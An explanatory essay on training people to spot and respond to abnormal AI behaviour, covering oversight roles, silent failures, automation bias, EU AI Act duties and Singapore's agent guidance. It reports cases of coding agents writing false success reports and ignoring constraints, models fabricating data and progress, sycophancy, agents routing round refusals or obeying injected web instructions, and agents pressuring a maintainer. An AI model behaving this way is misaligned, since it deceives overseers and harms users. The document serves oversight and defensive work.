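# Training operators and users to recognise and respond to abnormal behaviour of AI systems

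## Who watches AI systems and what counts as abnormal

Training in abnormal AI behaviour prepares the people who run or use AI systems to notice when a system goes wrong, and then stop or report it. Psychologists and engineers have studied for decades how people supervise automatic equipment in aircraft, nuclear plants and factories, and AI researchers now borrow heavily from that work. But AI systems differ from that equipment. A language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right, and an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as files, browsers or code) can finish a long piece of work before anyone looks at it.

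Most cases are undramatic. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a developer who asked a coding agent to repair a program that kept producing errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said they would now exist before the rest of the program looked for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent reviewed the code it had added and found that this code discarded every database instruction because each one began with a comment, so the edit had fixed nothing.

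The developer was the first person who could have noticed that the report was false, and responded about right by running the program before relying on the report, then telling the agent what still failed. Someone who runs the same agent for a whole team could have noticed that such reports keep turning out false, which the developer could not. If the database had held live customer records, somebody should have had the authority to halt the agent before it tried again.

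### Users, operators and responders

A user gives an AI system tasks or relies on its output, but isn't responsible for running it. Users see their own request and the answer, and they know best what they wanted. They can reject an output or end their own session, but usually can't stop anything else. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between users and overseers with a mental-health chatbot. The patient who talks to it is a user, while staff watch the conversation for signs of danger and have the right to intervene in the system. The patient can still report a problem to the staff, and Ditz and colleagues count such reports as an important signal in many applications. In a research seminar talk collected in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), Motahhare Eslami argued that users often find harms that formal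 audits miss.

An operator runs or supervises an AI system as part of their job. Operators can see logs, alerts and the results of many sessions, and they may override an output or pause a run within limits set by their employer. A responder receives reports of abnormal behaviour and has authority to halt the system altogether. Responders often see only what others pass on, so they depend on escalation, which means passing a concern by an agreed route to someone with more authority or expertise.

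*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hospital example involving all of these people. A radiologist corrects a single report drafted by an AI tool. A clinical safety officer reviews patterns of error across many patients, and a clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and informs the vendor. The paper stresses that these are roles and that one person may fill several. The radiologist both uses and supervises the tool, and in a small firm one developer may be user, operator and responder at once. The vocabulary isn't settled. The paper groups operators with users and reserves "overseer" for people assigned to monitor and intervene, most of whom would count as operators or responders in the sense above.

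### Meant, permitted, usual

Abnormal behaviour is an output or action that departs from what the system is meant, permitted or known to do. A system can depart from one of these baselines while keeping to the other two.

Behaviour that fails to serve an AI system's purpose can still count as normal if it is judged only by what such systems usually do. In another case that Yang and colleagues collected, a developer wanted a dropdown list on a web page. The agent changed one form, got the program to build and reported that all changes were in place, but the controls for adding and editing entries elsewhere on the page still used plain text boxes. The agent had broken no rule, and its behaviour wasn't rare. Of 435 work reports that the researchers sampled, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

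An AI agent can serve a user's purpose while exceeding what the user permitted. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. In one case, a developer asked for a minimal database change so that one column would accept empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. This may well have achieved the developer's goal, but it ignored the request to keep the change minimal. Violations of an explicit constraint were the most common problem, present in 38.33% of 16,118 episodes, and the more severe ones included unauthorised destructive commands. The figure excludes violations that nobody noticed, because Tang and colleagues counted an episode only when the developer objected.

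Behaviour can depart from a system's habits without being a fault. An agent that normally opens a dozen files might open four hundred one afternoon because somebody has asked it to rename a function that appears in all of them. This is unusual, but it is what the person wanted and allowed, so it is worth checking but probably not worth stopping. A system's usual behaviour can also vary widely. When Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared pairs of fault-free runs of the same model on the same task, the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The study used models from earlier generations and only 24 tasks, so the figure may not apply elsewhere. Still, if variation is anywhere near that size, one odd run is weak evidence of a fault.

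Operators and users are also suited to different baselines. Operators have records of what is usual, which a user with a single session lacks. Users know the purpose best, but they often leave part of it unsaid. In 44.10% of the episodes where an agent misread the developer's intent, Tang and colleagues traced the misreading to a gap in the request. Permissions are the easiest baseline for everyone to check, if someone has written them down.

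### Failures that show and failures that do not

A visible failure is a fault that produces a clear sign in the system or its surroundings, such as a crash or an error message, while a silent failure triggers no alarm, error message or failed test. Kraishan tested both kinds by inserting one fault into each run of software environments in which agents book travel, trade shares or manage files. In some runs, a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a renamed input, and the agent received an explicit error. In others, the tool appeared to work but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing.

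The agents treated the explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and the silent wrong values in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where Kraishan had inserted no fault, so the two detection rates were about 64 and 32 percentage points above that background rate. Instructing the agents to check every result made no difference. People who rely on an agent's output therefore can't assume that it will report a silent fault.

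An AI system may turn an internal error into output that is coherent, fitting and false, which *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) calls "fail-plausible". The paper bases the idea on 22 documented incidents in a single running system, so it shows that this happens but not how often. Tests offer limited protection. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) catalogues 170 confirmed silent failures in the work of AI agents, including 22 in which the agent left out an entire security control that the task required. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend software in stages, found that an agent's success on its own tests barely predicted its success on tests it had not seen.

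An agent's own report is weak evidence that its work succeeded. According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents reported completion and named no shortcoming in 73% of the work that passed and in 52% of the steps that failed. Such a report was therefore only about 1.4 times as likely after success as after failure.

Silent failures are dangerous mainly because people often don't check a system that seems to be working. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself. In a case collected by Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that a website was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was for the previous version, and the new one had not started. A developer who accepted the report without checking the version number would be showing automation bias.

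Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real reliability warrants, so checking a very reliable system only occasionally is sensible. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) says that people are being rational when they turn their attention elsewhere because a system performs well, until a long run without bad consequences makes them careless. If 37 of every 100 work reports contain a false claim, and a manager checks ten at random and catches every false claim in them, about 33 faulty reports still get through. The same ten checks would be generous for a system that went wrong once in ten thousand reports.

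The resulting mistakes come in two forms. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a brain bleed that the AI tool did not mark on the scan. A commission error is acting on the system's wrong advice, as when the tool marks a healthy region and a doctor orders treatment for it.

### Why automated monitoring still needs people

Another program could do the checking. Yang and colleagues built one using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It compares each claim in an agent's report with the record of what the agent did. Any checker, human or automatic, can be judged by its hit rate, which is the share of faulty cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound cases it flags by mistake. The program had a hit rate of 86.98% and a false-alarm rate of a little over 2%. The same model, given only a plain request to find unfaithful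 claims, had a hit rate of 59.71%.

Those are good results, and anyone who runs coding agents at scale would benefit from a similar monitor. But it missed roughly one false claim in eight, and a person who waits for the alarm will miss those too. It also works only from the record, so it can't take into account what the developer wanted but never typed, or anything else the record leaves out. Someone also has to notice when the monitor itself breaks. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, only 9.33% of episodes reached a visible resolution, and 91.49% of those resolutions took an explicit correction from the user.

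Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made that last point about alarm systems in industrial plants, as part of a larger argument that researchers on AI oversight still cite. The argument is roughly that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and automation has removed the occasions for using them, so a once expert operator who has only been watching may now be an inexperienced one. Yet the operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling, which takes more skill than normal operation.

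Knowledge also fades without use. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge expected people to retain little from classroom theory without practical exercises. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not acquire.

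Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also can't check a computer's decisions one by one if it was installed because it makes decisions faster and better than they do, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously" and that the most successful ones, where people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

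She recommended regular practice, either on the real plant for a short period in each shift or on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training to teach general strategies for diagnosis. She found it ironic to drill operators in following instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. She also warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. This is an early objection to planted faults, which are known errors that a trainer puts into a drill or into live work to test whether people catch them. The objection seems stronger for live work than for a drill, where everyone expects trouble.

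Bainbridge based this argument on other people's studies and ran no experiment of her own. Parts of it fit AI agents better than others. Nobody has to steer a coding agent by hand, and she recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Her point about knowledge applies more directly, because a developer who no longer writes code gets less practice at seeing what is wrong with it. Gaube and colleagues call it a central dilemma that using AI may erode the expertise needed to oversee it. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies had persisted despite large improvements in speed and reliability, though it relied on published cases and couldn't establish how widespread the ironies were.

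### What a supervisor needs, and how much of it training can give

Even a well-practised supervisor may be unable to help. Sterz and colleagues propose that a person's oversight is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The person must know enough about the situation to see the risk and what would avert it (epistemic access), be able to change the outcome by acting (causal power), be able to decide on that action and carry it through (self-control), and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

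Sterz and colleagues suggest that training could in principle serve all four. It clearly helps most with access to information. Gaube and colleagues split successful monitoring into having the right information, detecting the relevant cues in it and interpreting them correctly. A course can improve detection and interpretation, but it can't supply information that nobody recorded. One way to improve both skills may be failure exposure, in which people meet real or staged failures of the system instead of only hearing that it can fail.

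Training does little to give operators the power to intervene. It can teach them where the stop control is and what happens after someone presses it. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that routinely ignores objections, which training cannot fix. Laws that require employers to give supervisors authority as well as training address this gap.

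Training can improve self-control only in part. People can learn to notice sooner that their attention is slipping, but training can't overcome exhaustion or a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

Intentions are even harder to influence through training. Training can help people who do their job badly because nobody told them what it requires. But Sterz and colleagues describe a recruiter whose duty to pick the best candidates conflicts with the duty to guard against unfair scores from an AI tool. They also note that a supervisor who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand. Whoever designs the job is responsible for both problems. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that interface designers may be unable to prevent outright ill will, and there is little reason to think trainers would do better.

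The conditions may also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. People can feel less knowledgeable without knowing less, but if lacking a choice also reduces what operators know, training them to recognise abnormal behaviour will be partly wasted when they have no way to act on what they see.

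## What laws and official guidance require of training

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this training a legal duty for organisations, not for the individuals who watch an AI system. These organisations include providers, which develop AI systems or put their own names on them, and deployers, which use AI systems for anything other than private purposes. The Act uses "operator" for providers, deployers, importers and similar businesses. It refers to the people who run a system day to day as staff, or as persons "to whom human oversight is assigned".

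Article 4 of the Act covers general knowledge of AI at work. Articles 14 and 26 cover the supervision of high-risk systems, a legal category that includes uses such as recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It rewrote Article 4 and postponed Articles 14 and 26.

### Article 4 before and after July 2026

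*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, compares the old and new wording of the AI literacy duty. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who use AI systems on their behalf. They now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". A new sentence adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

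The change is roughly a move from a duty to achieve a result to a duty to make an effort, although the old wording already required only an employer's best effort. The bigger loss is the phrase "a sufficient level", which set the target. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, still refers to a sufficient level in its summary of the new duty, but the enacted article does not contain the phrase.

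When training staff, employers must take account of what those staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. A hospital would find it hard to justify showing nurses and programmers the same half-hour video. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that the duty applies to organisations of any size, to the use of general-purpose chatbots, and to contractors as well as employees. It says employers do not need certificates, standardised courses or an AI officer, but advises them to record what training they gave, how long it lasted and who attended.

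The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. Someone can meet this definition without ever having seen the system they use go wrong, so the AI literacy duty has little to do with catching faults.

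The Bundesnetzagentur's suggested syllabus has the same gap. It begins with the basics of data and AI, moves on to the technology and risks of the organisation's systems, and ends with training for particular roles. An employer could complete every stage without showing anyone a wrong output. The syllabus is optional, and an employer could add fault recognition to the training for particular roles, but Article 4 does not require it. Experiments also suggest that people can remain prone to error after general AI literacy courses.

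### Relief for small firms or a lost standard

The case for the softer wording is clearest for small businesses. Under the old text, the owner of a four-person accountancy practice that used a chatbot to draft letters would have had to decide what level of literacy was sufficient, because Article 4 didn't define it. White & Case conclude that businesses now run less risk if an individual turns out to know too little. The European Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply, and both the Commission and the member states must help smaller firms in particular.

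It is also reasonable to argue that no fixed level could suit everyone. Bundesnetzagentur makes this point about training formats, since a standard course can't fit both a software developer and a clerk. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) calls the change a pragmatic recalibration and welcomes lawmakers' decision to keep the duty. AI Campus offers AI courses, so it has an interest in employers still having to train people, but its description seems fair.

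The objection is that an employer can now buy a course, record who attended and have a reasonable claim to have complied, without checking whether anyone learned anything. Under the old text, a regulator could at least have asked whether the staff knew enough.

The new wording softens the duty for large firms as well as small ones, even for a bank with 50,000 employees that can easily afford to test its staff. Lawmakers could have limited the softer duty to smaller companies, as they did with simpler technical documentation and lower penalties elsewhere in the amended Act.

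Weakening Article 4 probably makes only a modest difference for everyday uses like the accountant's letters, because "sufficient" was vague and the old duty already had limits. It matters more for high-risk systems, because Article 26 will require competent supervisors for those, but not before December 2027. Until then, the weakened Article 4 is the only one of the three articles that employers have to follow. General law may fill part of the gap. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if it leads to harm, though this helps people who have been harmed more than staff who should have been trained beforehand.

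### Article 14 and what a supervisor must be able to do

Article 14(4) comes much closer to describing training in abnormal behaviour, although it never mentions training. It is a duty on the provider, who must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can do certain things, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, those people must be able to:

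- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produced;
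- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state".

A provider can meet these requirements partly by building features into the system and partly by specifying measures for the deployer to take. One such measure could be a course for supervisors, and the list works fairly well as an outline for it.

The first item covers most abnormal behaviour. It less clearly covers an agent that works well but exceeds its permissions, though "unexpected performance" probably includes this.

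The item on automation bias is weaker because it is only about awareness. A radiologist can know what automation bias is and still accept a scan that the AI tool has wrongly marked as clear. To do more than satisfy the wording, a trainer would have to give people practice in checking the AI's output.

Operators need to practise overriding and stopping an AI system so that they know what happens next. If an operator stops an agent halfway through moving customer records from one database to another, some records may be in the old database, some in the new one and some in both. The operator then has to know whether the system is in a safe state and what to check if it isn't.

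Article 14(4) mainly covers two of the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues propose, knowledge and the power to act. It does little to address exhaustion among supervisors and does not address employers that reward speed.

### Article 26 and who gets the job

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

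Article 26 of the Act lists competence separately from training, so sending someone on a course shouldn't be enough if they still can't do the job afterwards. This is the Act's strongest requirement for the people who watch AI systems, but the article sets no syllabus or test and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An employer therefore has to work out what is "necessary" from the system and the risk.

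The authority also has to be usable when needed. A nurse who has learned to recognise an implausible dose recommended by an AI tool arguably lacks the necessary authority if she needs a manager's signature to ignore the recommendation and the manager has gone home.

Deployers must also monitor a high-risk system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use. Those instructions will probably shape much of the training, and staff who learn only from a manual will know only the failures it describes. Information about failures can also get lost between companies. Article 25 covers one such case, where a business substantially modifies another company's high-risk system, or changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one, which can include informing it of "known limitations and failure modes". This duty does not apply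 if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. They must then inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately, and other provisions set deadlines for reporting.

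None of this can start until staff realise that something reportable has happened, which can be difficult. Death, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure are hard to overlook. But the Act's definition of a serious incident also includes a malfunction that leads to a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights. A recruitment tool that unlawfully marks down applicants from one ethnic group could meet that definition while appearing to work normally. A course that used only crashes and outages as examples would not prepare a recruiter to recognise such an incident.

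### Later dates and different sectors

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for recruitment, education, border control and access to essential services. For AI systems that serve as safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The delay gives businesses time to prepare while officials finish the technical standards and guidelines, but it doesn't much reduce the work businesses will have to do.

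The rules also vary by sector, and the most demanding one applies to remote biometric identification. Under Article 14(5), a deployer can't act on a match until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified it. But a large exception allows EU or national law to waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, although a false match in these areas could do serious harm.

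Financial institutions already subject to EU rules on internal governance can meet the monitoring duty in Article 26 by following those rules. This doesn't apply to the paragraph on competence, so a bank that uses a high-risk system to assess borrowers still has to assign competent people to oversee it.

The rules for manufacturing are less settled. According to White & Case, the 2026 changes removed machinery from the list of products whose safety components must meet the full high-risk rules, and further legislation will have to set rules for it. A factory manager whose staff supervise an AI-controlled robot arm therefore can't rely on Articles 14 and 26 alone to work out their training duties. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

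### Singapore's guidance for AI agents

The AI Act applies to AI systems in general, whereas Singapore has published guidance specifically about agents. The country's Info-communications Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued the first version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January 2026 and, after feedback from more than 60 companies, published version 1.5 in May. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the framework as guidance that recommends measures, so employers aren't legally required to follow it.

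The framework separates people who deal with an agent, such as a customer asking an airline's agent about a refund, from people who use one in their work. Customers need information more than training. The organisation should tell them that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, what they should double-check and which human to contact if it malfunctions.

IMDA recommends that employees who work with agents get training as well as that information. The training should cover when to use an agent and when not to, how to instruct it and what actions it can take. It should also cover common failure modes, such as hallucinations (confident statements that are false) and "getting stuck in loops after errors", so that employees can recognise and report them. Refresher training should cover new features and common mistakes.

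The framework gives more specific advice for people who approve or supervise an agent's actions. They should learn to spot when an agent reasons inconsistently or relies on outdated policies, and should know that its written reasoning may not accurately reflect why it acted. They also need expertise in the subject the agent is working on. The framework's example of someone without it is a person who has an agent write software from plain-language requests but lacks the engineering knowledge to judge whether the code is robust.

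Some of these failure modes are much easier to see than others. Almost anyone will eventually notice an agent that repeats the same step. An agent that applies last year's refund policy may give a polite, consistent and wrong answer, which a supervisor can catch only if they know this year's policy. For such faults, training supervisors in the work itself may help more than training them in AI.

IMDA shares Bainbridge's worry that skills fade, and points out that agents are taking over the entry-level tasks that used to train new staff. It therefore says employers should identify the core skills of each job and give people enough training and real work to keep those skills.

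The framework's case studies describe what some companies teach, although the companies supplied the accounts themselves and there are no figures on whether the training worked. X0PA, which sells AI recruitment software, teaches users about situations in which its agents are likely to misjudge people. The agents may misread an unusual career path, or give a less confident assessment of a candidate with little recorded history. Interview agents may also fail to take full account of how a candidate communicates. Specific examples like these are more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, because a recruiter who sees a career break on a CV knows to check the agent's assessment. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, so the same material would be a sensible start for a European employer preparing for Articles 14 and 26.

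Workday, another software company, gives users factsheets on what its human resources agents can and can't do. For example, the agents can't make promotion decisions or initiate changes to a worker's record. A factsheet is cheaper than most forms of training, and an employee who has read it and sees an agent altering a record can tell straight away that something is wrong, without understanding how the agent works.

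The design of Tencent's coding agent reduces the need for training somewhat. The agent asks for approval before it changes files or runs commands, and it explains complex commands in plain language. In one example, it tells the user that backing up a database will not modify the original. This helps people who can't read the command, but they have to rely on the agent's own account of what it is about to do, which can be false.

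### Checking whether supervisors are competent

Unlike the AI Act, the Singapore framework suggests ways to measure how supervisors perform after their training. Employers can track how often supervisors reject or change an AI agent's actions and how long they take to respond. IMDA suggests that supervisors who very rarely reject or change actions may be rubber-stamping them, and that very quick responses may be a sign of fatigue or automation bias.

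Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret unless the employer also knows which decisions were wrong. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong. A perfect supervisor would override exactly those 20, a rate of 2%. A supervisor who overrode 20 decisions at random would have the same rate but would, on average, catch fewer than one of the errors.

The table compares who has to be trained, in what, and whether anyone has to show that they are competent.

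| Rule | Who | In what | Must competence be shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 (in force) | Staff and others who use AI systems on an organisation's behalf | General AI literacy, adapted to the person and the context | No. Bundesnetzagentur advise keeping records of training |
| AI Act, Article 14(4) (from December 2027 or August 2028) | People who oversee high-risk systems | Limits of the system, anomalies, automation bias, interpretation, overriding and stopping | No. The provider must make these abilities possible |
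| AI Act, Article 14(5) (from December 2027) | At least two people who verify each biometric match | Whatever is "necessary" | They must be competent, but there is no set test |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) (from December 2027 or August 2028) | People whom the deployer assigns to oversee high-risk systems | Whatever is "necessary" | They must be competent, but there is no set test |
| Singapore framework (voluntary) | Employees who work with agents | Suitable uses, instructions, range of actions, failure modes and core job skills | No |
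| Singapore framework (voluntary) | People who approve or supervise agents' actions | Failure modes and how to evaluate requests for approval | No test, but employers should audit how well oversight works |

A German company that uses an AI recruitment tool can satisfy Article 4 today by running a suitable course and, if it follows the regulator's advice, recording who attended. From December 2027, it will also need a recruiter who is competent to oversee the tool. An attendance list would be poor evidence of that competence. The recruiter's hit rate and false-alarm rate on cases with known answers would be better evidence, but the company would have to design that exercise itself.

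## The signs of abnormal behaviour that training should teach

Before a company can test its recruiter on faulty cases, somebody has to work out what a fault looks like to a recruiter. Official lists of training topics name failures such as hallucination but mostly leave out what a person would see on the screen. A syllabus is more useful if it starts from observable signs. For each sign, it should give the harmless event that most resembles it, a check to tell the two apart, and a first response.

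The harmless events matter because serious faults are rare. A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model and what it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model, reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. Suppose a supervisor reviews 10,000 responses that include one such case, spots it, and also becomes suspicious of 2% of the harmless ones. That makes about 200 false alarms for one real fault. If a quick check clears 95% of the false alarms, about 11 cases remain, including the real fault, and a person can investigate them properly. Without the check, the supervisor will probably learn to ignore the sign.

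### Learning what is normal first

People will struggle to interpret most signs unless they know how the system usually behaves. The University of York's healthcare guidance, *Handling change during operation*, recommends that hospitals first describe a course of care as staff actually carry it out, so that everyone knows what the AI contributes and how much authority it has. Clinicians also need to learn the system's weaknesses to recognise abnormal behaviour.

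For an AI agent, the record could cover how long runs take, how many files change, how often the agent retries a failed step and which outside services it contacts. It should give ranges, because normal runs vary. A supervisor can't tell from its length alone whether a 40-minute run is abnormal. It is worth checking if the longest of the last fifty similar runs took 18 minutes, but not if one in ten takes 40 minutes.

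Someone also has to check the early runs against what the agent is meant and permitted to do, or faults already present in the record will look normal.

The York guidance distinguishes soft limits from hard limits. A system may cross a soft limit, but this is a sign that a person may soon have to take over. It must never cross a hard limit. A long run would cross a soft limit, while touching the customer database could cross a hard one, even if it has happened often before.

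| What the person sees | Harmless event it resembles | Check | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision aid gives an ordinary answer to an unusual case | A rare case that the tool does cover | Compare the case with the tool's stated scope | Decide without the tool |
| The share of cases flagged keeps moving in one direction | A change in the mix of cases | Rerun old cases with known answers, then have an expert judge recent ones | Report the trend and check more cases by hand |
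| A high confidence score on a poor or ambiguous case | An easy case that looks hard | Ask a colleague to judge it without seeing the score | Set the score aside |
| A chat assistant cites a source that nobody can find, or that lacks the claim | A real source with the wrong year or page | Open the source and find the claim | Don't use the claim |
| The assistant drops its answer as soon as the user objects | The user has supplied a new fact | Ask again in a new session without hinting at an answer | Treat the question as unanswered |
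| The assistant's manner suddenly changes | The product has switched to another model | Look for a notice, or for the model's name in the log | Hold back anything sensitive |
| A user grows more upset as the assistant urges them on | Sympathy with someone who is upset for another reason | Read what the assistant urged, from the start | Bring in a trained person before checking |
| An agent acts outside its task | A necessary step that the user forgot to mention | Trace the action to the request and to a permission | Pause the agent |
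| An agent tries another route after a refusal | A retry after a lost connection | Read whether the refusal meant "not available" or "not allowed" | Stop the agent |
| An agent repeats itself or runs far too long | A large job or a slow service | See whether the last few steps changed anything | Stop, correct the instructions and restart |
| An agent reports success, but the result doesn't work | The person is looking at an old version | Try the current result | Reject the report and check its other claims |
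| An agent does something that a document or web page told it to do | The user asked it to follow that document | Find out who wrote the instruction | Stop the agent, cut off its access and keep the document |

### Decision aids and classifiers

A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as scans with and without a brain bleed. Its user often sees only the answer and perhaps a score, so a wrong answer looks much like a right one. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, warns that operators may have to diagnose AI "pathologies" from their symptoms as they emerge.

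When a tool receives an unfamiliar input, its answer will probably look normal, so staff must look for the warning sign in the case itself. Adelard notes that the data used to train a model should represent the job it will do. A tool trained on scans of adults may still return an answer for a six-year-old, in the usual format and with the usual score. Staff therefore need to know what the tool was built for and check that the case fits before they read the output. A card by the screen listing the ages, scanners and conditions the tool covers would be enough for most cases.

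Drift is a gradual change in a tool's results or accuracy, which nobody can see in a single case. If a tool normally flags 8% of 250 scans a week, or about 20, chance alone would put most weeks between 11 and 29, so a week with 14 is unremarkable. Five such weeks in a row would total 70 flagged scans instead of about 100. If nothing had changed, a total that low would occur by chance about once in a thousand times.

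If a tool that detects bleeds on scans starts flagging fewer of them, the hospital may have started scanning healthier patients. Rerunning a fixed set of old scans shows whether the tool has changed. If its answers are the same as before, the patients or the images have changed, but the tool could still be missing bleeds in images from a new scanner. A radiologist should therefore also read a sample of recent scans without seeing the tool's answers. Adelard distinguishes models trained once before use from those that keep learning during use. Operators of a model that keeps learning should rerun the old scans on a schedule, because its behaviour can change without anyone installing an update.

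A confidence score of 95% ought to mean that about 95 of every 100 answers with that score are right. A high score on a blurred scan may be justified, since the blur may not affect the part that matters, and a colleague's independent reading is a sensible check. Only an operator with records of past answers and whether they were right can check if the scores are accurate in general. If only 160 of the last 200 answers scored at 95% were right, when about 190 should have been, staff should stop reading the score as a probability.

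### Chat assistants

People often learn to check whether a cited source exists, but they also need to check that it contains the cited information. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that couldn't retrieve earnings figures, so it made them up and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, the model was answering a routine question about a county in California. To catch the fabrication, the user would have had to open the source and look for the figures. If a paywall prevents this check, the claim is unsupported, though it may be true.

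Users can also ask the assistant whether it found a figure or estimated it. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports another OpenAI case, in which an agent that had failed to find historical data proposed to invent plausible values and tell the user only if asked. An admission is useful in such a case, although a denial is only weak evidence that the figure is real.

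Users can easily test for excessive agreement, the fault that made an update of GPT-4o notorious in 2025, by opening a new session and arguing for the opposite view. If the assistant agrees with that too, its agreement isn't evidence for either view. An assistant can also be too agreeable towards the business that runs it. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more willing than its recent models to follow a business's standing instructions to assert something the model knew to be false, if the model judged the harm to be low. Users can't usually see those instructions, so an operator should read them when several users report the same false claim.

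A sudden change in an assistant's manner often has a harmless cause. For example, when certain safety filters are triggered, Fable 5.1 hands the request to an older model, which answers instead. In one Anthropic test of attacks hidden in web pages, the older model took over in about 16% of attempts. Those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks when Anthropic switched the extra safeguards off, although an outside benchmark found no such difference between the models. Even when a switch explains the change, an operator should still look at what the assistant has been reading, in case it contains an attack.

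An assistant's encouragement of a distressed user is the hardest of these signs for users to notice, because they are the ones being encouraged. OpenAI describes a conversation in which a user had tied their worth to getting a reply from a girl, while the assistant gave step-by-step advice on how to have an emotional impact. The user's worsening mood signalled that the advice was doing harm. Staff who watch such conversations should first involve someone trained in crisis support, since an unnecessary call does little harm. They can then compare the user's mood with what the assistant urged. Users can learn a simpler rule, which is to stop and talk to a person if they feel worse after each exchange.

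OpenAI also describes an assistant that repeatedly promised to work in the background, gave delivery times and fabricated its progress. Some products can work in the background, and they usually display the running task. If no running task is shown, the user should assume that nothing is happening.

### AI agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published an unusually full account of agents exceeding their task. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and pressured its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers'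 safety filters, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary use.

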